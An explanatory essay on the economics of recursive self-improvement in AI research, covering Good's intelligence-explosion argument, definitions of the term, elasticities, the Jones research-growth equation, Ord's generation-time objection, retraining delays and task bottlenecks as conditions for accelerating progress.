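# The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement: Feedback Loops, Elasticities and the Evidence for Calibrating Them

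## What it means for AI to improve AI, and the terms the question needs

Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems contribute to the research that produces later, better AI systems. For most of the field's history, people did that research alone. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that some research staff delegate all their coding. If a better system speeds up research, the next system arrives sooner and can speed up research again. Economists who study this loop ask when it accelerates on its own and when it fades, with each round adding less than the one before.

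### Good's argument

The idea of AI improving AI goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. He concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

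Economists object to Good's word "unquestionably". His premises establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. Suppose the second machine is 50% more capable than the first, and each later gain is half the previous one. Capability then runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, never reaching 2, even though every machine is more capable than the one that designed it. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "proportionality thesis" that would rule out such cases (2010, quoted in the economist Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Under this thesis, gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, but whether they do is an empirical question.

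The feedback loop could fail in at least two ways, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Returns may diminish, because researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. Chan and colleagues note that a steady rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more research labour. The loop may also hit a bottleneck, an input that AI cannot supply, such as the chips for testing ideas. The research group Epoch AI has published a further objection, that extra researchers help only as far as people can divide research into tasks, carry them out simultaneously and recombine the results, a limit that standard growth models leave out.

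None of this rules out an explosion. According to the Epoch AI article, automated research would still probably produce one. Trammell and Korinek, who review how full automation would affect the whole economy, conclude that automating research would hasten the transformation but "may not produce it in isolation". Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. So the explosion that Good said "must" follow is conditional, and the condition depends on quantities that people can try to measure.

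### One term, several meanings

Much of the public argument goes wrong before it reaches those quantities, because "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, grouped people by how they use the term. Some apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Others require full automation, and still others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising.

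The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains quickly die out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Fortune (2026) has a slightly looser definition, which requires "little human intervention" rather than none. Nathan Lambert's newsletter essay *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, requires that the loop be closed, that each round yield more than the last, and that friction not wear the gains away. Lambert expects friction to wear them away, and so predicts "lossy" self-improvement instead.

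So Ord can say that recursive self-improvement is under way and Anthropic can deny it without the two disagreeing about the facts. Even one person may need two senses of the term. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic piece, distinguished a "maximalist" version (AI designs its successor) from a "prosaic" one (a compounding speedup of the labs' productivity) in a newsletter that month, which Cunningham also quotes.

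The broad meaning is the most useful because it leaves open how strong the feedback is. The stronger claims then have separate names. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI contributes to the research that improves later AI, however weakly | A model writes a tenth of the code for its successor |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | The growth rate of AI progress keeps rising although human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed | Doublings of efficiency take 12, then 10, then 8 months with no new outside inputs |
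| Software intelligence explosion | A self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone, with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed | The same doublings, on the same chips and with the same staff |
| Finite-time singularity | A growth path on which the modelled quantity would reach infinity at a definite date | Doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, which add up to 24 months |

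If a company's progress speeds up while it hires staff and buys chips, this does not yet show a self-sustaining acceleration, because the extra staff and chips might account for all of the speedup.

"Intelligence explosion" is harder to define than "software intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months or less, which does not require infinite capabilities. Ord shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching a singularity, the point at which a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. For example, if the number of digits in a quantity doubles every year, its growth rate rises without limit, but the quantity is finite on any given date. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. If a model predicts a singularity,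 some factor it omits must become dominant before that date.

### Why full automation does not settle the matter

Full automation sounds like the natural threshold. But it is neither sufficient for acceleration nor necessary, as two made-up laboratories show.

In the first case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes three times as much work as the last. With twice the workforce and three times the work, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the one before, so progress slows down even though no humans are involved. The first doubling takes 12 months, the second 18 and the third 27.

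People still choose every research direction in the second laboratory. Each new model lets the same staff do 1.5 times as much work, while each doubling of efficiency requires only 1.2 times as much work as the previous one. The first doubling takes 12 months, the second 9.6 and the third 7.7. Progress accelerates with people in charge, as long as each new model gives the same boost.

Anthropic believes that something like the second case is plausible. It reads its own evidence as implying "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good judgement about which problems to pursue. That inference depends on the gain from each new model not shrinking, which is far from assured. Anthropic also reports that human code review became a bottleneck once staff began to push more code.

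### Elasticities

The made-up laboratories differ in how strongly one thing responds to another, and economists express such responses as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay the same. In symbols, for an output $Y$ and an input $X$,

$$\varepsilon_{Y,X} = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}.$$

If one per cent more researchers make half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 over a wide range, doubling the researchers multiplies discoveries by $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41. Elasticities have no units and multiply along a chain of causes, so they suit feedback loops well.

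Bottlenecks call for a second concept, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price moves by one per cent. What matters for AI research is what happens when one input becomes abundant and the other does not. Let research output $R$ depend equally on labour $L$ and on compute for experiments $E$:

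$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

If both inputs start at 1 and labour increases tenfold while compute stays fixed, output rises 4.3-fold at σ = 2, 3.2-fold at σ = 1, where the formula becomes $\sqrt{LE}$, and only 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5. In that last case, even an infinite supply of labour could not raise output above 2. When σ is below one, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output. Whether σ is above or below one therefore matters a great deal to a laboratory with millions of AI researchers and few chips for their experiments.

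### Efficiency, compute and research effort

The standard measure of software progress in AI is algorithmic efficiency ($A$), the inverse of the training compute (computing power) needed to reach a given capability. When researchers find a way to get the same result with half the compute, $A$ doubles. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple version based on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings of $A$. GPT-2's accuracy is now easy to match, and Cunningham and colleagues caution that a fuller account would include practical capabilities and how the gains depend on model scale.

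Training is only one of the things a laboratory does with its chips. Suppose its researchers have an idea for a better training method. They may first train fifty small models to see whether it works, and that is experimental compute. AI coding agents, which write the code for those tests, run on inference compute, the computing power for running finished models. If the idea survives, the final model that uses it takes training compute. All three can draw on the same chips, so more of one may mean less of another. They also enter the loop at different places: experimental and inference compute help to find better algorithms, while training compute turns those algorithms into a more capable model. (Serving customers takes inference compute too, but only the part that goes into research helps the search for better algorithms.)

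Research effort ($R$) is a single index of all the inputs to that search: human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ now.

Combining people and machines into a single index assumes that every input acts on the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption explicitly because it lets them use the history of human research to predict the effects of AI research. AI can add to the index through more copies or smarter ones, but many models track only the number of copies. Ord remarks that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a labour explosion, and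 treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on improving intelligence.

### Two measures of capability

Capability itself is the hardest part of the loop to put a number on. Economists mostly rely on two measures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. The amount of capability a point represents is a convention, so Cunningham and colleagues have to choose a conversion to calculate an elasticity from the index. They define capability as the exponential of the score. A different conversion would change both the elasticity of capability with respect to its inputs and the elasticity of what capability affects with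 respect to capability, but not the product of the two.

METR's time horizon has more natural units. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. The doubling time has shortened from seven months to about four. A twelve-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for twelve hours, nor that anyone can rely on it for a task of that length, since it fails half of them. (The trend looks the same at 80 per cent reliability.)

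METR is also running out of tasks long enough to measure the time horizon of new models. It put Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, at 16 hours or more, near the top of what it could measure without new tasks. The index has a related problem because models can go from failing a benchmark to nearly perfect scores within two years, after which the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones.

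Harder tests would fix that problem, but they would not close the gap between passing tests and doing research. Chan and colleagues warn that success on benchmarks can fail to raise productivity in real work. Lambert's essay for Interconnects gives a reason to expect this especially in AI research: agents do well at improving one metric, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Two models with equal benchmark scores could therefore differ a good deal in how much they help a laboratory build the next one, and the feedback loop depends on that help.

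### The core loop

Higher algorithmic efficiency yields a more capable model from the same training compute, the more capable model adds to research effort, and greater research effort raises algorithmic efficiency further. Each link in this loop has its own elasticity. If one per cent more efficiency raised capability by 2 per cent, and each per cent of capability raised research effort by 0.3 per cent, then one per cent more efficiency would raise research effort by 0.6 per cent.

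METR's researchers consider the link from capability to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain one. Efficiency also affects its own growth directly, since past discoveries can make the next one harder or easier to find. If they make it harder, the loop accelerates by itself only when the extra research effort more than makes up for the added difficulty.

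## When one feedback loop accelerates: the basic model

Economists had an equation for the race between research effort and rising difficulty long before AI could do research. In the growth models of the early 1990s, the growth rate of knowledge depended on the number of researchers, so a growing research workforce should have made economies grow faster and faster. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. Economists who study AI now use its central equation with algorithmic efficiency $A$ in the place of knowledge:

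$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the amount by which efficiency rises per year, $R$ is research effort and $\delta$ is a constant. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

More effort speeds up progress, and (if β is positive) past progress slows it down.

The exponent λ measures how well research works in parallel. If λ is one, doubling the effort doubles the yearly gain. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, suspects the true value is lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's discoveries. At λ = 0.7, doubling the effort multiplies the gain by only 1.6.

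The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as $A$ rises. Jones compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. But past discoveries also help, since researchers build on them, and β is the net result of the two effects. If β is zero, the equation reduces to the earlier models, and constant effort gives a constant growth rate. If β is between zero and one, each researcher adds more per year as $A$ rises, but not enough to keep the growth rate constant. If β is above one, each researcher adds less per year in absolute terms too.

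Suppose β is one and a laboratory's research effort never changes. The yearly gain stays the same size, while each doubling requires twice the gain of the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes twelve and the third twenty-four, and ten doublings take 511 years. To keep up a steady pace, the laboratory must keep adding effort. In the long run, with effort growing steadily, $A$ grows λ/β times as fast as $R$. This ratio is the return to research:

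$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

At r = 1.5, every doubling of research effort brings one and a half doublings of efficiency. (While effort grows at a steady rate, current and cumulative effort double equally often, so it does not matter which of them one counts.)

### Letting AI supply the effort

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The simplest assumption is that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, because chips that could run one AI researcher can run two once $A$ has doubled. Strictly, $A$ refers to the compute for training a model, so this assumes that running the model gets cheaper at the same rate. If $R = cA$ for some constant $c$, the Jones equation becomes

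$$\dot{A} = \delta c^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

The growth rate now depends on $A$ alone. It rises with $A$ if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than one. If r is less than one, growth slows, and if r equals one, growth is exponential.

The same result follows from counting. When $A$ doubles, the AI workforce doubles and gets through $2^{\lambda}$ times as much useful research per month, but the next doubling requires $2^{\beta}$ times as much of it. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The made-up laboratory in which the workforce doubled while the work tripled had λ = 1 and β = 1.58, so its r was 0.63 and its progress slowed. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. That number passes one at the same point as λ/β but otherwise differs from it.)

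The table shows how long doublings take, in months, if β is one and the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 10.4 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Tenth doubling | 20.9 | 6 | 1.7 |
| First ten doublings together (about a thousandfold gain) | 121 | 60 | 35 |
| First twenty doublings together (about a millionfold gain) | 605 | 120 | 43 |

Ten doublings take ten years at r = 0.8 and three at r = 1.2. Twenty take fifty years at r = 0.8 and less than four at r = 1.2, so estimates of r need to be fairly precise to be of much use. A loop too weak to accelerate can still matter a great deal. In the r = 0.8 column, it delivers in ten years what constant effort would deliver in 511.

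The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference λ − β. The pace doubles after every 1/(λ − β) doublings of efficiency. In the r = 1.2 column the difference is 0.2, so the pace doubles after every five doublings of efficiency. That column uses λ = 1.2 to keep the arithmetic easy, although duplication of work would keep λ below that. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but the pace doubles only after every ten doublings of efficiency, and the thousandfold gain takes 45 months instead of 35.

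### Multiplying along the loop and adding the loops

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition without requiring research effort to rise in step with efficiency. In their diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it affects, and each arrow has an elasticity. In the basic model, $A$ affects $\dot{A}$ by two routes. The direct route is the effect of existing algorithms on the difficulty of finding new ones. The other route, the core loop, runs through AI capability $C$ and research effort $R$.

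The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total effect is the sum over all routes. With the core loop written in the order in which it runs, progress accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R} > 1.$$

The threshold is one because the growth rate is $\dot{A}$ divided by $A$. If the sum is 1.1, a 1 per cent increase in efficiency raises the efficiency added each year by 1.1 per cent, so the growth rate rises by about 0.1 per cent of its previous value. If the sum is 0.9, the same increase lowers the growth rate by about 0.1 per cent of its previous value.

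In Jones's equation the direct elasticity is 1 − β, and the elasticity of $\dot{A}$ to research effort is λ. Putting these in, subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β (which must be positive) gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first factor is r. The product of the other two is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by one per cent. If effort is proportional to efficiency, that product is one and the condition simplifies to r > 1.

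The product could easily be something else. In the numerical loop introduced earlier, it was 0.6. Take λ = 1 and β = 0.7, so that r is about 1.4. The direct route contributes 0.3 and the core loop 0.6, for a total of 0.9, so progress slows down even though r is well above one. With β = 0.5 the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. When the product is 0.6, progress accelerates only if r exceeds about 1.67. So while people still do much of the research, and better AI raises total effort less than proportionally, r > 1 is too lenient a test. It could also be too strict, if better algorithms made AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous.

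Cunningham and colleagues also drop Jones's assumption that the elasticities are constant. Their condition applies to a loop at one moment, so a loop that meets it today may not meet it later, for instance because an input has become scarce. They consider even a temporary acceleration notable.

### Why the equation runs to infinity

When r is above one in the proportional model, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, and such a series has a finite sum. At r = 1.2 in the example, each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last. Ten take 35 months, twenty take 43, and infinitely many take 46. Written as a curve, the solution is

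$$A(t) = A_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{t^{*}}\right)^{-1/(\lambda-\beta)},$$

where $t^{*}$ is the date of the singularity, about 46.4 months in. Efficiency is up about twenty-thousandfold at month 40 and nearly fifty-millionfold at month 45, and it passes every finite level before month 47.

The equation can be useful even if its prediction for month 47 is wrong. Many processes that start out exponential later level off into an S-shaped curve, and economists still call the early part exponential. Ord argues that a curve like this one could likewise fit for a short time, but over a very large range of capability, before progress reaches a ceiling. The ceiling could be the best possible chip, the best possible neural network or a lack of data on some subjects. Limitations in the AI that started the process could also stall it much earlier. Jones's equation cannot represent these limits because its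 diminishing returns are the same at every scale and can therefore slow progress but never stop it.

For some measures, an infinite value would not be strange. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100 per cent. METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task, but the model could still be poor at other things. Infinite algorithmic efficiency would mean more, but perhaps less than it seems to, because a laboratory with unlimited effective compute might still not know how to train a model for work whose quality nobody can score.

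### Ord's objection: the loop takes time

Ord has a more basic objection to these singularities, one that would hold even if there were no ceilings. Part of it concerns the form of the equation. Economists usually make $\dot{A}$ proportional to a power of $A$, and with a power every path that is faster than exponential runs into a singularity. With other functions this is not so. If $\dot{A} = f(A)$, climbing a small distance $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, and the whole climb to infinity takes

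$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

There is a singularity only if this integral is finite. It is finite for $f(A) = A^{1.001}$ but infinite for $f(A) = A\log A$. In the second case, $A$ grows as an exponential of an exponential, like the earlier quantity whose number of digits doubles every year. This case could arise if there were $A$ AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another.

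Ord concedes that this category is narrow, and that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily exclude a process from it. The point would be minor on its own, but the rest of the objection widens the category a great deal.

In a differential equation, every gain feeds back immediately. In a real laboratory, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put the model to work before it can contribute to the next improvement. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so $A$ is finite on that date, however fast it is growing.

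The step-by-step and continuous versions can differ enormously. Suppose $A$ starts at 1 and rises by $A^2$ on every trip around the loop, and each trip takes three months. $A$ is 2 after one trip, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and it reaches about 3.3 million after fifteen months. In the matching differential equation, $A$ reaches infinity after three months, when the step-by-step version has only doubled.

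A singularity therefore requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough that infinitely many trips take a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of a year do not meet it, because their sum grows without limit, but trips of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do, because they add up to about 1.6 years. The only other requirement is that $A$ eventually passes every finite level, which it can do even if it rises by less on each trip.

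Both requirements must hold for there to be a singularity. If trip times fall as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of the trip, there is no singularity even when every trip multiplies $A$ by $2^{A}$. If they fall slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, there is a singularity even when the $n$th trip adds only $1/n$ to $A$. Doubling times are a poor guide to whether a singularity occurs, because they can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays fixed, if each trip brings more doublings than the last.

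Ord describes a toy model, published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which this condition holds. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed halves the time until the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third half a year, and the singularity arrives after four years. Chip factories could not keep halving the time they need to bring out a new generation, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any important loop could keep halving the time each cycle takes. A new system for printing chips takes decades to develop, and a better method of pretraining takes months. A better scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools, may take only seconds, but a model that only redesigned its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements.

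Ord therefore pictures a different kind of explosion, in which growth starts out exponential, at the pace of human researchers. It then speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, and settles into a much faster exponential once that time can fall no further. Later it levels off at some ceiling. Ord says even this could be dangerous, because a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would pack a decade of progress into each year.

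### How much of the basic model survives

The threshold survives. Suppose that new algorithms add to the AI workforce only after a fixed delay $T$, while researchers can build on them at once. Writing $B$ for $A^{\beta}$ turns Jones's equation into

$$\dot{B}(t) = k\,B(t-T)^{r},$$

with $k$ a constant. Without the delay, an r above one gives a singularity. With any fixed delay there is none, because today's rate of progress depends on a value of $B$ that was already finite some time ago. Growth is still slower than exponential when r is below one, exponential when r equals one, and eventually faster than every exponential when r is above one. So the objection changes what happens beyond the threshold, but not where the threshold is.

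It also limits what anyone can conclude from data. A singularity depends on how the loop behaves as $A$ grows without limit, so measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or exclude one unless the analyst assumes a form for the equation. Ord gives the example of monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent. If growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, $A$ would eventually grow faster than any exponential but never reach a singularity. Self-sustaining acceleration is easier to test for, since the condition Cunningham and colleagues derive applies to one moment at a time.

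Training runs are the most obvious delay. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from the research group Forethought, puts a leading developer's training run at about three months. Its central guess is that, ignoring training time, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, as in the r = 1.2 column above. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires halving the training run. One more doubling of efficiency allows this, because a laboratory can then train an equally good model with half the compute, and so in half the time. Progress therefore still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five.

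Forethought's spreadsheet models give a larger slowdown. They start on the day AI takes over all the research, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, and calculate the number of months until the equations reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 30 days | Retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
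| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought attributes the difference between its two methods to timing. The simple count assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when full automation arrives. The spreadsheets assume that automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. Neither method includes improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts and tools or more efficient ways to run a model, and these could make the process faster.

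Ord's condition explains why both calculations still allow a singularity. In the simple count, training time can keep halving forever. In the spreadsheets, the AI trains continuously, so a better training method helps immediately and the generation time is effectively zero. Forethought does not expect capabilities to become infinite either, and thinks they will reach some other limit first. But a minimum length for a training run would end the acceleration even if capabilities had no limit.

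In the r = 1.2 example, suppose each trip round the loop brings one doubling and no trip can take less than three months. The sixth doubling takes exactly three months, as does every later one, so growth is exponential from then on. Ten doublings take 38 months instead of 35, but twenty take 68 instead of 43, and the singularity at month 46 no longer occurs.

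## How human labour, compute and uneven skills can limit the loop

The basic model adds people and AI researchers together as if they all did the same work. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, because extra students do not help with work that no student can do. Extra copies of an AI system likewise do not help with work the system cannot do. If AI can do only some research tasks, the remaining tasks may limit how fast research advances.

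### Tasks that hold each other back

The usual model of these limits comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019). It treats research as a large set of tasks, such as obtaining data, analysing it and solving equations, with machines taking over a growing share. The tasks are complements, so doing one very well does not make up for doing another badly.

This produces a version of the Baumol effect. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Overall growth then depends increasingly on the slow ones. Likewise, if AI makes coding almost free, a laboratory's progress comes to depend on the work its staff still have to do.

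Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, $L$ the amount of human labour and $X$ the amount of AI labour, counted in human-researcher equivalents. If the laboratory spreads AI labour evenly over the tasks AI can do, and human labour evenly over the rest, each task gets either $X/\alpha$ or $L/(1-\alpha)$. Combining the tasks with a constant elasticity of substitution σ gives

$$R = \left[\alpha^{1/\sigma} X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

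At σ = 0.5, with human labour set to one, this becomes

$$R = \frac{1}{\alpha^{2}/X + (1-\alpha)^{2}}.$$

Without AI, research effort would be 1. With half the tasks automated, unlimited AI labour raises it at most fourfold, since the first term in the denominator vanishes and the second is 0.25. With nine tenths automated, the limit is a hundredfold. The fourfold gain has two parts: people now work on half as many tasks, so each of those gets twice the labour, and the automated half no longer holds back the total, which doubles it again. (In the earlier example at σ = 0.5, output could not rise above 2 because nobody moved to other tasks.)

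| AI labour (human labour = 1) | Half the tasks automated | Nine tenths automated | 99 per cent automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

The top row shows a different limit, the amount of AI labour. With AI labour of 10, research effort is 11 whether AI can do 90 or 99 per cent of the tasks. Spreading the same AI labour over more tasks leaves less for each, and beyond a certain point it is best for the laboratory to return people to some of the tasks that AI could do. Research effort is then the sum of human and AI labour.

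Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives several reasons for a σ of around 0.5. An earlier study that he co-wrote covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found complementary inputs in every one, with a median that corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. However, that study looked at variation in the people on a project, not in the machines. In computing, Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a system's parts in the way that σ = 0.5 implies. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This last point suggests strong bottlenecks but does little to establish the value of σ.

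Jones calculates what such bottlenecks would mean for a research field with a fixed budget, a third of which now goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. If AI took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, and machines became infinitely productive at all of their tasks, progress would be four times as fast. If AI took over nine tenths, progress would be 225 times as fast. Even with infinitely productive machines, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks to make progress ten times as fast.

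Long-run research growth also depends on whether automation continues. Aghion and colleagues show that if σ is below one and ideas get harder to find, a one-off increase in the automated share raises the amount of research but not its long-run growth rate. If AI takes over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a constant number of staff can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing workforce. At σ = 0.5, halving the human share of tasks each year quadruples the human limit each year.

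Spending can be a poor guide to how far this process has gone. Aghion and colleagues simulate the same mechanism in goods production and find that workers still earn about two thirds of all income when they do almost none of the tasks, because the few they still do are essential and expensive.

### Two conditions for acceleration

Aghion and colleagues argue that if σ is below one, a singularity requires machines to take over every task, because if humans keep any fixed share of tasks, their scarce labour eventually limits progress. Tadepalli instead lets the human share keep shrinking as algorithmic efficiency $A$ improves. Progress can then accelerate without limit, even though humans still do some tasks at every level of $A$.

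Tadepalli assumes that

$$X = cZA^{\eta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-\alpha = A^{-\mu}.$$

Here $Z$ is a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers and $c$ is a constant. When $A$ rises by one per cent, the same chips supply η per cent more AI labour, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. Tadepalli calls the first change "efficiency" and the second "capability", a narrower sense of the word than performance on benchmarks.

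Research effort faces the two limits visible in the table. It cannot exceed what the human tasks allow, nor can it exceed the total supply of labour:

$$R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}} = L A^{\mu/(1-\sigma)}, \qquad R \le L + X = L + cZA^{\eta}.$$

As $A$ grows, the slower-growing limit takes over, and research effort ends up rising in proportion to $A^{m}$, where $m$ is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). Putting this into Jones's equation makes the growth rate of $A$ proportional to $A^{\lambda m-\beta}$. It keeps rising only if λm is greater than β, and since $m$ is the smaller of two numbers, both have to be large enough:

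$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1.$$

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, from the basic model. If AI could do everything and η were one, only the efficiency condition would remain, and it would reduce to r > 1.

Three hypothetical laboratories illustrate the conditions. The examples assume σ = 0.5 and λ = β = 1, so each doubling of $A$ requires twice as much research as the last.

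| Laboratory | Growth in AI labour per doubling of A | Growth in the human limit per doubling of A | Eventual length of each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap AI that learns few new tasks (η = 2, μ = 0.25) | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.4 times as long |
| Versatile AI that stays expensive (η = 0.5, μ = 1) | 1.4-fold | 4-fold | 1.4 times as long |
| AI that improves in both ways (η = 1.2, μ = 1) | 2.3-fold | 4-fold | 0.87 times as long |

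In the laboratory with cheap AI, the automated tasks soon cost almost nothing, and progress is limited by the work that people still do, so making AI even cheaper would not help. In the laboratory with versatile AI, the models can do nearly everything, but the chips run too few copies of them, and learning more tasks only spreads those copies more thinly. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because without them the AI workforce has a fixed size and cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find. In the third laboratory, progress accelerates, but only as fast as the AI labour supply allows, so the surplus in capability adds nothing in the long run.

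Davidson and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in their model of the wider economy, where bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. It is hard to say whether it will. According to Chan and colleagues, there are no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate or how tightly they would constrain progress. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short.

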